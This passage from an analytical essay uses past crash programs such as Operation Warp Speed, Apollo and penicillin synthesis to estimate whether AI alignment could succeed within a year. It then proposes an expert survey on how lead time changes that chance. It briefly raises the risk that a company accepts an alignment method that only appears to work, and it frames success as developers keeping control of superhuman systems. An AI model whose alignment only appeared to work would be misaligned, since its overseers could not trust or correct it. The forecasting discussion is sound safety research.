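| Germany is left out | 29% | 43% | 17% |

The most consistent 12-month rule would ignore the sponsors' own deadlines and count both Warp Speed and the ventilators as successes, which gives the second row. Warp Speed would pass even if judged by doses delivered, since deliveries reached 300 million after eleven and a half months. A forecaster who thinks late protection is worthless could instead hold both programs to their original deadlines, which gives the third row. Either rule is defensible if the forecaster chooses it in advance.

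A larger concern is that these eight programs mix famous successes with failures added to balance them, so their proportions don't come from any complete record. Adding VaxGen's vaccine and ZMapp as two more failures would lower the equal-weight estimate to 20 percent, and adding a few more successful wartime or pandemic projects would raise it. A larger set can be assembled quickly. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled 53 cases of past counterinsurgency conflicts in little more than 36 hours to help the military in Iraq. But a larger hand-picked set can look more precise while remaining just as biased.

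Weighting programs by the length of their windows also introduces a less obvious form of selection, because sponsors tend to set a one-year deadline when they think one year might be enough. The pandemic programs get high weights partly because they planned to deliver quickly, and they made those plans partly because they had promising candidates or existing products. Apollo's planners set a later date because they knew the task was bigger. If an AI company has nine months only because a rival is close behind, its window is not evidence about whether alignment can be done in that time. The 40 percent estimate is therefore probably too high for a program whose deadline is unrelated to the difficulty of the work.

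### Why this is not the chance that alignment succeeds

The calculation estimates how often programs of this kind met goals their sponsors had chosen, and those goals varied greatly in difficulty. Buying and building 30,000 ventilators has little in common with understanding a mind more capable than one's own, even with the same deadline and budget. An AI company could also raise its chance of success by choosing an easier goal, such as repairing its training environments, without making superintelligence any safer.

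Weighting can't correct for a way in which all the cases differ from alignment. All eight programs had a clearer test of success than alignment has. If a forecaster halves every weight for that reason, the estimate stays at 40 percent and the effective sample size stays at 6.6, because both formulas depend only on relative weights. Doubling the weights of penicillin synthesis and the HIV vaccine, the two cases closest to research with a missing idea, lowers the estimate only to 32 percent. Any further correction has to come from an argument about alignment itself.

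Some of those arguments would raise the estimate. AI systems may do research much faster than the people in past programs did, and alignment experiments usually need computers instead of factories. Others would lower it, especially the danger that a company will accept a method that only appears to work. We can't use the eight cases to compare the size of these effects. They also don't cover the chance that a company launches a full effort, since the calculation starts at full authorization.

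The estimate is more useful for a limited goal with a test agreed beforehand. Suppose a company commits a year and most of its staff to making its systems secure enough that outside attackers fail to break in. A forecaster could reasonably start with a 15 to 40 percent chance of success, then adjust for the company's record and the attackers' strength. For "solve the alignment of superintelligence in a year", no figure in that range deserves much trust.

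### Asking experts about lead time

Some supporters of a slow, internationally controlled transition to superintelligence have proposed the more direct approach of surveying thinkers they respect on how the chance of successful alignment changes with the years of lead time a developer spends on it. They expect years or decades of lead time to improve the chance substantially over none, but the survey would show whether other experts agree and how much they think each extra period would help.

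The answers would form a curve, which is more useful for decisions than a single probability. Suppose an expert gives a 20 percent chance of success with no lead time, 30 percent with six months and 34 percent with a year. The first six months add 10 percentage points and the next six add 4. If the expert also gives 70 percent with ten years, the few months a company could provide matter less than an international agreement that provided a decade. No set of past crash programs can provide these figures, because nobody ran the same program twice with different amounts of time.

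Experts who disagree about the overall danger may still agree about the value of lead time. One might put the chance of success at 10 percent without lead time and 20 percent with a year of it, while another might put it at 60 and 70 percent. Both think the year adds 10 percentage points. A survey should therefore report how much each person's estimate changes with lead time, as well as the average estimate.

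Such a survey would have its own selection problem, because organizers who invite the people they most respect may get answers close to their own views. They could reduce this problem by writing down a rule for invitations, inviting both people who expect alignment to be easy and people who think current approaches are hopeless, and publishing how many declined.

The forecasting tests also suggest how to collect estimates. According to INFORMS, Green and Armstrong concluded from their companion study that decision makers have no good grounds for relying on experts' unaided judgment in conflicts. Respondents could first list past cases and rate their similarity, then give a private estimate, and only then discuss and revise it. Keeping both estimates would show whether discussion changed anyone's mind, but not whether it made the forecasts more accurate.

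The survey should also define "success" specifically, for example as the developer keeping control of its systems for ten years after they surpass human ability. It should ask respondents to assume that the company spends the lead time on safety, and ask separately how likely that is. Otherwise, one respondent may give a low figure because alignment looks difficult and another because companies look unwilling, and the organizers won't be able to tell the two reasons apart.
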